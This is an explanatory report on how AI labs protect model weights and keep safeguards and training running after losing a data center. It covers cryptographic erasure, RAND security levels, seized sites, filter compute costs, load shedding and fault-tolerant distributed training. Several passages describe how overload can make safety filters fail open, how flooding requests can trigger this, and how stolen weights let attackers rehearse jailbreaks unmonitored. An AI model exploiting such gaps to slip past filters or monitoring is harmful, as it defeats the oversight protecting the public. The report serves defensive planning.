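
### Erasing weights by destroying the key

Overwriting every disk at a large site takes hours and requires machines that still respond to commands. Destroying the disks' encryption key takes moments and can be done far from the site. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for NIST as SP 800-88 Revision 2, is the standard US guide to erasing storage. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary, the guide's "clear" method overwrites the storage that users can reach, "purge" defeats even laboratory recovery, and "destroy" ruins the device physically, for example by shredding it. Destroying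 the key, called cryptographic erase, is a form of purge.

The method works only if the weights were encrypted from the moment they reached the disk and the lab destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups of the key service and on any server that has loaded the model. If the lab destroys the central key while B is still running, B's disks are protected only after B's servers have stopped and lost their own copies. NIST (2025) lists new guidance in the revision on erasing keys and on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. A lab that relies on a remote key service should check its design against that guidance before an emergency.

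### RAND's security levels

Labs and their critics discuss weight security using a scale from a 2024 RAND study. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access control, encryption where practical |
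| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | A key management system, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, fewer places where weights are stored |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, keys that nobody can recover if lost |

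RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of requirements for AI data centers at that level.

The SL scale is less informative once a site has been seized, because a site could meet most of SL3 and still have very little protection the day after its capture. Guards, approval by a second employee, alarms on unusual downloads and limits on network speed all depend on the lab still running the building. At 1 gigabit per second, 2 terabytes of weights take almost four and a half hours to send, but a captor can carry the disks out instead. Protection then depends on encryption, where the keys are kept and whatever the chips enforce by themselves.

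In 2026 the labs do not claim to be safe from determined states. Anthropic's February Risk Report describes protections for its stronger models against most non-state attackers, but excludes state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims to make most of a list of key security improvements by July 2027, but says the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". GovAI notes that Anthropic's policy includes RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. The training delay Amodei announced in November was meant partly to protect the next model's weights better.

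Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026. The standard for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+", which adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. This is one outsider's impression, but it is consistent with what the two companies say. None of this suggests that a lab could stop an army that held the building from getting readable weights.

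### Lawful seizure, capture and salvage

A host government can seize a site without breaking its own law. It can order the local subsidiary, the cloud provider and their staff to hand over equipment and passwords, and forbid them to erase anything. Employees who obey headquarters instead might go to prison. The lab can protect them by ensuring that nobody in the country can release a key. It also needs legal advice before it opens the site, because withholding a key held abroad may be lawful even where erasing a disk in breach of a court order is not.

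If an armed group seizes the site, there is no time for legal action. The group may threaten local staff, so it helps if they can't decrypt anything and the group has reason to believe this. Staff should not have to stay behind to destroy equipment, so keys held elsewhere and servers that stop automatically have to protect the weights.

Salvage is much slower, and engineers, insurers and demolition crews may handle disks from a ruined building for months. Some of those disks may still be readable. A building fire doesn't destroy disks as reliably as controlled incineration, so a lab should treat every disk as intact until someone has accounted for it. If the disks were encrypted and their keys are safe, a missing disk is mostly a gap in the lab's records and is unlikely to expose the weights.

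A company can also lose control of a site that its own employees are still running. The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and packages most of its chips in China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the company's technology and production were leaving Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, and China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

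In October the Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers and said they could refuse instructions from the Netherlands. Headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the main Chinese plant and warned customers that it could no longer vouch for chips made there. The Chinese unit replied that it had stocks and would find other suppliers. Headquarters also accused it of misusing company seals, the stamps that make documents binding in China. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company remained split.

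In the Nexperia dispute, local managers kept the machines, the workforce and the seals without the use of force, and each side had a government's support. The seals served much the same purpose as a lab's signing keys. Headquarters had leverage only because the plant needed more wafers. A lab in the same position would have less leverage, because an AI site that already has readable weights needs no further deliveries. The lab would have more leverage if the site's servers needed a new key from abroad whenever they restarted and a new lease every half hour, but local engineers with full control of the servers could eventually remove the lease check or copy the weights.

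### Chips and weights in the Gulf

The Gulf states have ambitious plans for AI data centers, and data centers there have recently been attacked. *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates persuaded the Trump administration to give it the same access to advanced US chips as European countries. Iran has threatened a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials said OpenAI would eventually take 20% of the campus, but OpenAI had not signed a lease as of September 2026.

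The safeguards made public mostly address the risk that chips, or access to them, might reach China. In May 2025 the UAE promised Washington strong protections against this, and US officials said that American companies would run the data centers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department required both to meet strict security and reporting conditions but gave no details of them in its announcement.

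Even less is public about weights. In 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that one option for the company's partnership with G42 was a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the part of a data center that held the chips and weights and restrict who could enter it. This would help against a dishonest employee or contractor, but would do little to stop the host state's police. The published summaries of these deals do not cover who would hold the keys, or what would happen to the weights if the host government changed sides or lost a war.

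The surest protection is to keep the most dangerous models out of sites that could be destroyed or seized. A lab could serve a weaker model from the Gulf and send harder requests elsewhere, though this would make answers slower and the site less valuable. Host governments may object, since many want frontier AI on their own soil. A lab that agrees to run frontier models there should at least assume that it might lose the site while a model is running.

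### Erasing a site that may hold the only copy

Suppose gunmen are approaching site A during a training run, and the lab can still send an erase command. Erasing is worthwhile if p × H is greater than V, where p is the chance that the gunmen would otherwise get readable weights, H is the harm that would follow, and V is the value of the work the lab would lose. As before, the run costs $120,000 an hour.

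A recent copy at another site lets the lab erase early. If site C received a checkpoint six hours ago, V is $720,000. If A has the only copy of a 90-day run, V is about $259 million. If H is $5 billion, a figure used purely for illustration, the lab should erase A when p is above about 0.014% with the copy at C, or about 5% without it. Without the copy, executives will be tempted to wait for better information until the erase command can no longer reach A. Nobody can estimate H well, but the second threshold is 360 times the first whatever its value.

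But each copy is also a target, and RAND warns that thieves can exploit a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected. The copy at C should therefore have a different key from the one at A, and the lab should check beforehand that it can restore the copy. This check is more important with SL5's unrecoverable keys, because a lab that loses such a key also loses the model.

Erasing a site's storage to protect the weights could also destroy its logs, which may show what a user, an intruder or the model itself did before the loss. Destroying the logs could be a crime if investigators are likely to need them. The lab can mostly avoid this problem by encrypting logs and weights with separate keys, so that it can erase the weights and keep the logs. It should also continuously copy the logs to another site.

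If the key is stored at another location, the lab usually doesn't have to erase anything in the first hour. Withholding the key protects the disks just as well for the time being, and the data can still be recovered or investigated later. The lab might still want to destroy the key because someone could steal it or a court could order the lab to produce it. Destroying the key after such an order may be illegal, so the lab should agree with its lawyers in advance on when it would do so.

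### Presuming theft without proof

Copying weights doesn't remove the original, so the disks may come back looking untouched and the lab may never find proof of theft. If the lab waits for proof, it could spend months protecting itself against the wrong threat. If it announces a theft too early, it may cause alarm, tell the captors what they have and damage its business for no reason.

The lab can act in stages. It should take the first-hour steps on suspicion alone, because they are easy to carry out and reverse. It can also warn a few government officials in confidence and say how uncertain it is. It can reasonably wait a little for evidence before making a public announcement or withdrawing a related model, because those steps are harder to reverse.

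The lab should presume theft, even without proof, if someone else controlled the building while the weights were readable or a usable key was within reach. It need not presume theft if the weights were encrypted, the key was elsewhere and the servers had stopped before anyone got in. If a captured site relied on confidential computing, the presumption should grow stronger with each week that skilled people have the machines. The lab should also presume theft if it can't establish what state the weights were in, which is a good reason to record the last confirmed state during the first hour.

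### After the weights are taken

RAND deliberately left planning for this stage out of its study, but noted that a leading model had already leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice. A lab can't recall a copied model or update the copy's safeguards, but it can still reduce the harm.

The lab can tell governments what the model is capable of, so they know where to look for misuse. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can give defenders early access to its own copy so they can fix the flaws first. It can also give cloud companies ways to recognize the model and ask them not to run it. Courts can order legitimate businesses to delete copies. Requests to cloud companies and court orders would do little against a state with its own data centers, or against captors who still hold the site's chips.

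Someone with the stolen weights can also practice getting around the model's safeguards without limits or monitoring, then try what works on the version the lab still offers to the public. The lab should expect more such attempts, including on closely related models, and may have to add filters and review more conversations. Both take computing power, and the lab will have less of it after losing the site.

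## Keeping safeguards running with less computing capacity

When a lab loses a data center, about as many people as before will try to use its models in the first hours, but there will be fewer chips to share among the filters, the monitors and the paying users. The lab may also want the staff who review flagged conversations to answer customers or help with repairs, which would leave fewer people for review. Someone will eventually suggest turning the filters off for an afternoon to free up computing capacity. How much this would free up depends on how much computing the filters use, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures.

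### What the filters cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one language model checked what the user sent and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that these checks added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model.

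The next version needs much less computing because it reuses work the main model has already done. While a model writes, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which the chips normally discard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple formula, called a probe, that uses Claude's activations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The probe screens every exchange with almost no extra computing. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic in a one-month trial, go to a separate classifier for a second check. The new system's extra computing was 3.5% of what the previous generation needed, and testers who tried to break it found serious weaknesses less often.

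Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new compute overhead is roughly 1% for traffic to one model, Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with 3.5% of 23.7%, which is about 0.8%.

A lab's full set of filters will need more computing than this, because these classifiers cover only weapons. OpenAI also uses a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. Other labs can probably reduce the computing their filters need as Anthropic did, since running a check that needs little computing before one that needs more is an old technique. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

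The example lab normally runs its AI service on 30,000 chips at site B and 10,000 at site C. Suppose it loses B when answering every user would take 32,000 chips without filters. If filters add a fraction f to the computing for each answer, C can meet a fraction 10,000 / (32,000 × (1 + f)) of the demand.

| Filters at site C | Chips left for answers | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 31.3% |
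| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers (1% extra) | 9,901 | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's highest figure (16% of the total) | 8,400 | 26.3% |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers (23.7% extra) | 8,084 | 25.3% |

With the 2026 classifiers, turning the filters off frees 99 chips and lets the lab serve another 0.3% of demand. With the 2025 classifiers, it frees 1,916 chips, but the lab would still turn away more than two-thirds of demand. The lab could instead get the same number of chips by taking about 3% of those at site A, where it trains its models.

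The less demanding system may need more computing in a crisis. The separate classifier accounts for nearly all of the computing it uses, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the share of exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious. If news of the disaster led people to test the lab's defenses and that share rose from 5.5% to 22%, the filters would need about 4% extra computing. A lab should therefore reserve enough capacity for such a surge. Setting aside 500 of C's chips would still leave enough to meet 29.7% of demand.

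The offline monitor runs on 2,000 chips at site A, so it would survive the loss of B. If the lab lost A instead, B and C would have more than 7,000 spare chips, and the lab could rebuild the whole monitor there without turning anyone away.

The lab can treat human reviewers' time as another kind of limited capacity, one that extra chips do not increase. If urgent flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the lab should accept fewer requests until they catch up. It should also avoid moving reviewers to customer support, even though they would be useful there, because it would be hard to get them back.

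### The order of cuts

Once the lab has reserved capacity for its safeguards, it has to decide who gets the rest. No frontier lab is known to have published the order in which it would cut each group's capacity. The order below is an inference from how much each group would lose by waiting, and the amounts are illustrative.

| Order | Work the lab cuts | Demand it removes, in chips | Customer demand left |
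|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal experiments | None from customers | 32,000 |
| 2 | Bulk jobs | 6,000 | 26,000 |
| 3 | Free use | 9,000 | 17,000 |
| 4 | Long agent tasks | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | Ordinary paying users | Up to 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Exempt | Critical users | None | 1,000 |

The lab should stop internal experiments first because nobody outside the lab is waiting for them and it can repeat them later. Stopping them frees chips mostly at site A, which can't serve customers without some preparation. The lab should keep running the evaluations it needs before it can release a restored model, and should continue any use of the model to fix the outage.

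Bulk jobs are requests that customers submit in large batches and collect later, such as summarizing a million documents. By default, Google treats batch jobs as work it can drop when its systems are overloaded, because the jobs can retry minutes or even hours later.

The lab cuts free use next because it has no contract with these users. This is the least comfortable cut, since some people who can't pay may depend on the model more than those who can. But there are many free users, and a banned user can easily open another free account, so cutting free use also reduces the load on filters and reviewers.

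Long agent tasks use a lot of computing per customer, and stopping one halfway can leave the work in a bad state. The lab can refuse new tasks from the start of the emergency and let existing ones reach a safe stopping point. Many will have finished by the time it has cut free use. This order assumes that monitoring works. If the monitor is down, the lab should stop agents before cutting anything else.

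In the example, these cuts reduce demand to 9,000 chips' worth, which C can meet with the 2026 classifiers. With the 2025 classifiers, it would have to turn away about 11% of ordinary paying users' demand. The lab could spread that shortage by limiting each customer's usage or by giving shorter answers. Either is better than letting requests fail at random, because customers can plan around a limit.

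### Who should be exempt

The Yandex outage shows how hard it is to guess who depends on a data center. Besides payments and glucose monitoring, the strikes disrupted services at St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport, Meduza reported. Services did not come back in order of need. Kommersant reported that by 14 October users could again animate photos with Alice, but the baby monitor on Yandex's home speakers was still unreliable and the speakers could not make calls. Yandex may have restored the easiest services first.

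A customer could reasonably be exempted if losing the model could hurt someone within hours and there is no fallback. Hospitals that use the model to sort emergency cases, emergency dispatch centers, and power companies using it to manage a blackout would qualify. A bank's customer service line probably wouldn't, but the system that lets people withdraw money might. The lab has to check customers' claims and agree on the list before an outage, because during one, large customers will all say they are critical.

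Critical users should be exempt from the cuts, but the filters should still check their requests, because an attacker who knew that some accounts were unchecked would try to steal one.

### Shedding load

A site that accepts more work than it can handle may do less than before. Site C normally handles a quarter of the demand, or 8,000 chips' worth. When site B goes offline, C receives four times as much. If it accepts everything, requests wait so long that users give up and send them again. Some servers run out of memory and crash, the others take on their work, and soon those crash too. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can spread from one site to the next.

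The remedy is load shedding, which means refusing the excess early. It comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, the company never sends a data center more traffic than it can process, and it gives each request one of four levels of importance. An overloaded server rejects the least important requests first. Google also expects each service to have enough capacity for all its expected traffic in the top two levels. The example lab would meet this standard after losing B if it put ordinary and critical users in those two levels and its filters added no more than about 11%.

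Google found that counting requests is a poor way to measure load, because some requests take far more computing than others. The difference is extreme for language models, since one user may ask for the capital of Peru while another asks an agent to rewrite a company's software. A limit set in chips or tokens would be more accurate.

Rejected requests cause trouble of their own, because software usually sends them again. Google allows up to three attempts, which can nearly triple the load on a data center that is turning most requests away. For the example lab, the attempts would add up to about 2.7 times the original demand. If three layers of software each made three attempts, one request could become 27. Engineers call such a surge a retry storm. Google has several ways of preventing one:

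- Each client (the program sending the requests) may use only 10% of its requests for retries, which keeps the increase to about 1.1 times.
- A server that can tell the overload is widespread replies with an error that means "don't retry".
- Only the layer directly above the overloaded one may retry.
- A client that has sent twice as many requests as the server accepted over the last two minutes starts rejecting some of its own requests before they reach the network.

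A lab can build the last of these into the software it gives to customers, but it can't force customers to use that software. The lab also needs to limit incoming requests before they reach the filters. If each retry passes through an input filter before the lab rejects it, a retry storm can overload the filters even when the model has enough capacity.

### How a slow filter becomes a skipped filter

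Most online services set a time limit on each step, so that one slow step doesn't delay the rest. The operator has to choose what happens to a request when a filter exceeds its limit. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud, says that if filtering is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The customer receives the usual success code, with an error message in the part of the response that holds the filter's results. Microsoft advises customers to check for this message, so protection during an outage depends on whether each customer's programmers did so.

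This is defensible for an ordinary chatbot, especially as Microsoft separately monitors for abuse. The same design would be dangerous for a filter against weapons, because an overload slows the filters down. A simple queueing model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose one server checks requests that arrive at random, a check takes 0.1 seconds on average, and the time limit is 1 second including the wait. The chance that the wait and the check together take longer than t seconds is e<sup>−t(1 − ρ)/s</sup>, where s is the average time for a check and ρ is the fraction of the time the server is busy.

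| How busy the filter server is | Checks that exceed 1 second |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 61% |

A large pool of servers would cope better at the same load, but would also slow down sharply as it approached its limit. If the service fails open, it releases an unfiltered answer whenever a check is late, even though nobody has turned the filter off and a status page might still list it as running. Attackers could cause this delay by sending a flood of requests. Filters that reason at length are more exposed to delays than simple ones. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists among the model's limitations that it "can be time and compute-intensive".

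Load shedding can also cause the same failure. In Google's system, when a server makes further requests while handling one, they inherit its level of importance by default. If an AI lab's system did this, the filter's check of a free user's question would be low priority, and an overloaded filter server would drop it early. If the model's server treated the missing result as permission to continue, free users would get unfiltered answers. The lab should give filter checks the highest priority and, when it is overloaded, reject free users' requests on arrival.

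The basic fix is to make the system fail closed, so that it sends no answer without a result from the filter. The lab should also accept only as many requests as its filters can check in time, even if it has spare chips for running the model. It can monitor the share of answers sent without a filter result and raise an alarm if that share is above zero.

Anthropic's newer design offers a less drastic fallback. Its probe runs inside the model, so it doesn't need another server. If the separate classifier fails, the lab could block every request the probe flags, which would raise the refusal rate from 0.05% to about 5.5%. That would be too high in normal operation, but it would make little difference at a lab already turning away two-thirds of demand. Scientists would be affected most, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than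 the separate classifiers do.

### Adding capacity

The lab can also get more answers from each chip or find more chips. The quickest way is to switch users to a smaller fallback model. If that model needs a fifth as much computing per answer, C can use 6,400 chips to produce all the answers that would otherwise take 32,000. The filters stay the same size, so they would still need about 320 chips, bringing the total to about 6,720.

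That calculation depends on the lab having a probe for the fallback model. A probe fits the activations of one model, so the lab can't reuse the one it made for the main model. Without a probe, every exchange would go through the separate classifier. If the computing load rose in proportion, the filters would need about 5,800 chips and C could no longer serve everyone. A fallback model may also be an old one, with weaknesses the lab has since fixed in the main model, but it may not be capable enough to help with anything very dangerous, in which case simpler filters would be enough. Critical users should test the fallback model in advance, since a hospital may find that it makes too many mistakes to be useful.

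Taking chips from training gives the lab far more capacity. The example lab needs 22,320 more chips to serve everyone with the main model, and site A has 60,000. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, taking the chips it needs would cost about $45,000 an hour in lost training, or $120,000 an hour if the run can't continue on the remaining chips. Pausing the run is usually worth it if the outage will last more than a few hours, because the lab can resume training later but may lose customers permanently.

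However, A has never served the public and has no filters for customers' traffic. It also holds the weights of the unreleased model, and connecting the site to millions of customers would give attackers a new way to reach those weights. The lab would need to separate the serving machines from the research network and avoid using the monitor's 2,000 chips to serve customers. The model being served can behave slightly differently on A's hardware, so the lab would need to test it there first.

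Renting chips from another company takes longest to arrange, and others may want the same chips. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five. After the first strike in October 2026, Yandex moved workloads to other sites, warned customers that they might be unable to create new cloud resources and advised them to move elsewhere, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). After the third strike, its cloud platform went into emergency mode, which an analyst quoted by Meduza took to mean that its spare capacity had run out. Yandex sent customers to three competitors, so those who had not already reserved space there were all looking for it at once. A frontier lab would have even fewer places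 to go, because few companies have thousands of suitable chips idle.

Each source of capacity should meet certain conditions before the lab moves any traffic to it.

| Source | Safeguards | Security | Data residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback model at C | Its own probe, current filters and ban list, and a recent evaluation | Encrypted weights already at C, with a key the lab can release | C is in a country where the customer's data may go |
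| Training chips at A | Filters and ban list installed, and logs reaching the monitor | Serving machines separate from research systems and unreleased weights | The same condition, for A |
| Rented chips | The lab's own filters, set to fail closed, and logs reaching the monitor | Servers that prove what software they run, and keys that stay with the lab | A contract that names the country for both conversations and logs |

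A lab that uses leases can enforce these conditions. A's permission would cover only training, and the signers would extend it to serving only after the filters there had passed a test. For rented machines, the lab can withhold the key to the weights until the conditions are met. It should also find out what happens when the host's own filters fail, as Microsoft's guide shows.

Data residency affects who should move, because some customers, like the Gulf banks, can't legally send their data abroad. If C is the only surviving site in their country, the lab should keep C's chips for them and for critical users, and move everyone else to A. Moving customers in order of size or revenue could fill C with customers who could have gone elsewhere, leaving those who can't legally leave with no lawful service.

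## Continuing training and choosing a checkpoint to return to

If the example lab loses site A, it loses its training run as well as the chips it might have lent to customers. It then has to decide whether to continue training elsewhere, and from which saved copy of the model. Newer training methods can keep a run going through the loss of thousands of chips without anyone restarting it. This saves a lot of money, but removes a pause in which staff might have checked that the run was still supervised.

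### Why one fault stops a run

Most large runs use synchronous training. Each group of chips has a copy of the model and its own share of the next batch of data. The group uses its share to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to improve the model. The groups add their gradients together and all make the same change to their copies. That completes one step, and a long run can take more than 100,000 steps.

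No group of chips can finish a training step until every other group has delivered its gradient, so one broken chip delays all the others. Operators usually stop the whole run, replace the broken machine and reload every chip from the last checkpoint.

The more machines a training run uses, the more often it fails. Foreman (2026) calculates in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that if each machine fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 of them fails about 44 times a day. Meta's Llama 3 run failed less often, with 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours.

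Meta has since trained on about 100,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. At that size it expects a failure every 18 minutes, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Even after a lot of work to speed up restarts, recovery took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Some of the delay grows with the number of GPUs. Reopening the connections between them took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

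### Letting the other replicas carry on

Meta's answer is a method called FT-HSDP, for fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism. It divides the GPUs into replicas, which are groups of several thousand that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its own replica restarts. Each training step works like this:

1. Every replica reports the number of its next step to a consensus service, which the replicas use to agree on which of them are healthy.
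2. The replicas with the highest step number count as healthy and train on their data.
3. They exchange gradients. A GPU that waits 60 seconds without an answer, about three times the length of a normal step, treats the other side as failed.
4. In each replica, a lead GPU asks the others whether they finished the exchange. If they all did, the replica updates its weights. Otherwise it discards the gradients and tries the step again.

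A repaired replica has to catch up with others that are still training. Suppose the others are on step 100. The repaired replica copies a healthy replica's weights from the end of step 99. It does no training during step 100, so at the end of the step it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged. It then applies the same total as the others to the same starting weights, so all the replicas finish the step with identical models. The others rarely have to wait for the repaired replica.

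Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 GPUs, arranged as 12 replicas in four buildings. They killed one replica and let it rejoin. From the result they calculated how Meta would spend each 18 minutes, with 8 minutes at full speed, 3 minutes stopped and 7 minutes running on 11 of the 12 replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The 3-minute figure is slightly too low. In the test, the run stopped for about three minutes when the replica was lost and for another 100 seconds when it was readmitted. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of this to two avoidable delays and found fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test at full scale. With the stalls they measured, the same calculation gives about 72%, still far better than 44%. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, removing and readmitting replicas made the model's progress fluctuate for a while but did no lasting harm.

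The method should also help when a whole building fails, although nobody has reported trying it. If Meta spread its 12 replicas evenly over the four buildings, losing one building would leave nine. Those nine could continue training only if the consensus service also survived.

PyTorch, the open-source software that many labs use for training, has a similar system. In PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama*, engineers turned off checkpoints and trained a small model on 300 GPUs in 30 groups, deliberately causing a failure every 15 seconds on average. After more than 1,000 failures the model was still learning, because each restarted group copied the weights from a healthy one. This works as long as at least one group survives, which is a safe assumption when chips break but not when a building that holds all 30 groups catches fire.

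### Spreading a run over several sites

The need for electricity gives labs a reason to spread training across several sites, regardless of disasters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a prediction that by 2030 frontier runs will need data centers drawing five gigawatts, enough to power New York City. It is easier to find that much power across several sites than at one.

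Meta has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since it trained Llama 4. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's plans to extend such jobs across regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters (weights) across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training reached over 96% of the speed of a single site, though with only about 3,000 GPUs.

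Spreading a training run across several sites protects it only if the remaining sites can continue when one is lost. An ordinary synchronous run needs all its sites at once, so each added site makes it less reliable. The example lab's original shutdown command had the same problem.

The way a lab divides the work also affects what a captor could steal. Li and colleagues compare data parallelism, in which each building trains the whole model on different data, with pipeline parallelism, in which each building handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. They found that data parallelism between buildings suited models that use all their weights for every token. Pipeline parallelism could be faster for models that divide their weights among many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time.

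The location of the weights suggests a trade-off between the two arrangements, although neither was designed with seizure in mind. With data parallelism, training can survive the loss of a site, but any captured site may yield the complete model. With pipeline parallelism, losing one site stops the run, but a captor gets only some of the layers unless the site also stores full checkpoints. A lab that has to train in a country it doesn't fully trust might choose pipeline parallelism and accept the stoppages.

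### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Meta's replicas exchange gradients at every step, which requires fast links between them. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, needs much less. It divides the chips into learners, groups that each train their own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates. Each learner trains alone for H steps and then works out how far its weights have moved. For learner i, this outer gradient is

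Δ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub>(t − H) − θ<sub>i</sub>(t)

where θ<sub>i</sub>(t) stands for the learner's weights at step t. With N learners, the average is

Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>N</sub>) / N

A second, outer optimizer uses this average to update the weights from H steps earlier, and every learner continues from the result. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts that average and gets 0.92, halfway between the two learners' values. Google's version adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates and produces much better models.

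The original DiLoCo still had to wait for every learner. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published a version that does not, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central synchronizer, running on ordinary processors, keeps the shared copy of the model. In the experiments it divided the model into 24 fragments and updated one fragment at each step, so each fragment's turn came every 24 steps. An update goes as follows:

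1. The learners report how many steps they have taken, and how many tokens they have processed, since they last received the fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits until a quorum of learners has reported. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and combines their changes, giving more weight to those that have processed more data.
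4. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own version without stopping work.

Most of the experiments used a quorum of one, so the run could continue with a single working learner. In a test with eight learners on chips of different speeds, the model's average score on text benchmarks was 54.4 when the synchronizer waited for all eight, and 51.4 with a quorum of one and no extra wait. With the extra wait, the score was 55.3 and no learner was idle.

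Douillard, Rush and colleagues explain the design by analogy with the CAP theorem. Here, consistency means that every chip works with the same weights, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when the network fails. Synchronous training puts consistency first, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo lets the learners' weights differ for a while to gain availability and partition tolerance.

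To test it, the team simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds with 1.2 million chips. At that size, eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could shrink to avoid failed chips and 27% for one that couldn't. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of Meta's runs, the gap narrowed to 98% against 88%. A real model with 5 billion parameters, trained under the failure pattern for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 69.7 for the conventional method.

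These results have limits for planning for the loss of a site. The comparisons of model quality stop at 9 billion parameters, far below frontier size. The failures were random chip faults, and the simulated chips came back after a delay. A missile would permanently destroy many chips at once and may also destroy the synchronizer. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have managed over the same links. That experiment measured speed over long distances and did not test the loss of a region.

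### What a cut-off learner does

The paper's pseudocode for a learner, Algorithm 1, is a training loop that repeats until the global step count reaches the planned total. The learner updates this count only when it receives a message from the synchronizer, so if the network breaks, the count stops changing. Read literally, the algorithm then has the learner keep training until its data runs out, its hardware fails or someone turns it off.

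This is an inference from the pseudocode, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues do not discuss the case. Their appendices do not add a way to stop a cut-off learner either. The appendix on recovery limits how long a returning learner may take to fetch fresh weights, but it covers learners that stopped or restarted, not ones that kept running. Under the scheme in the appendix on snapshots, a learner saves its state when a marker arrives from the synchronizer, and the synchronizer leaves failed learners out of its checkpoints. A cut-off learner would therefore save no snapshots, and the lab's own checkpoints would not record how it had changed since it was cut off.

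Google's actual system might behave differently. Software called Pathways manages the machines, and a separate controlling program drives each learner. If the controlling program ran at another site, cutting the link would probably stop the learner, but the paper does not give the program's location. The design also suits the faults it was built for, because a learner that keeps working through a two-minute network problem wastes almost nothing.

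In ordinary pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, a few extra hours of training would mostly waste electricity. The danger is greater if the break lasts for weeks, because an untested model could grow more capable at a site the lab can't see. The danger is greater still in reinforcement learning with real tools, because the model acts on other systems while it trains. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, so it is easier to spread over distant sites, and labs may spread it this way more often as it becomes a larger part of training.

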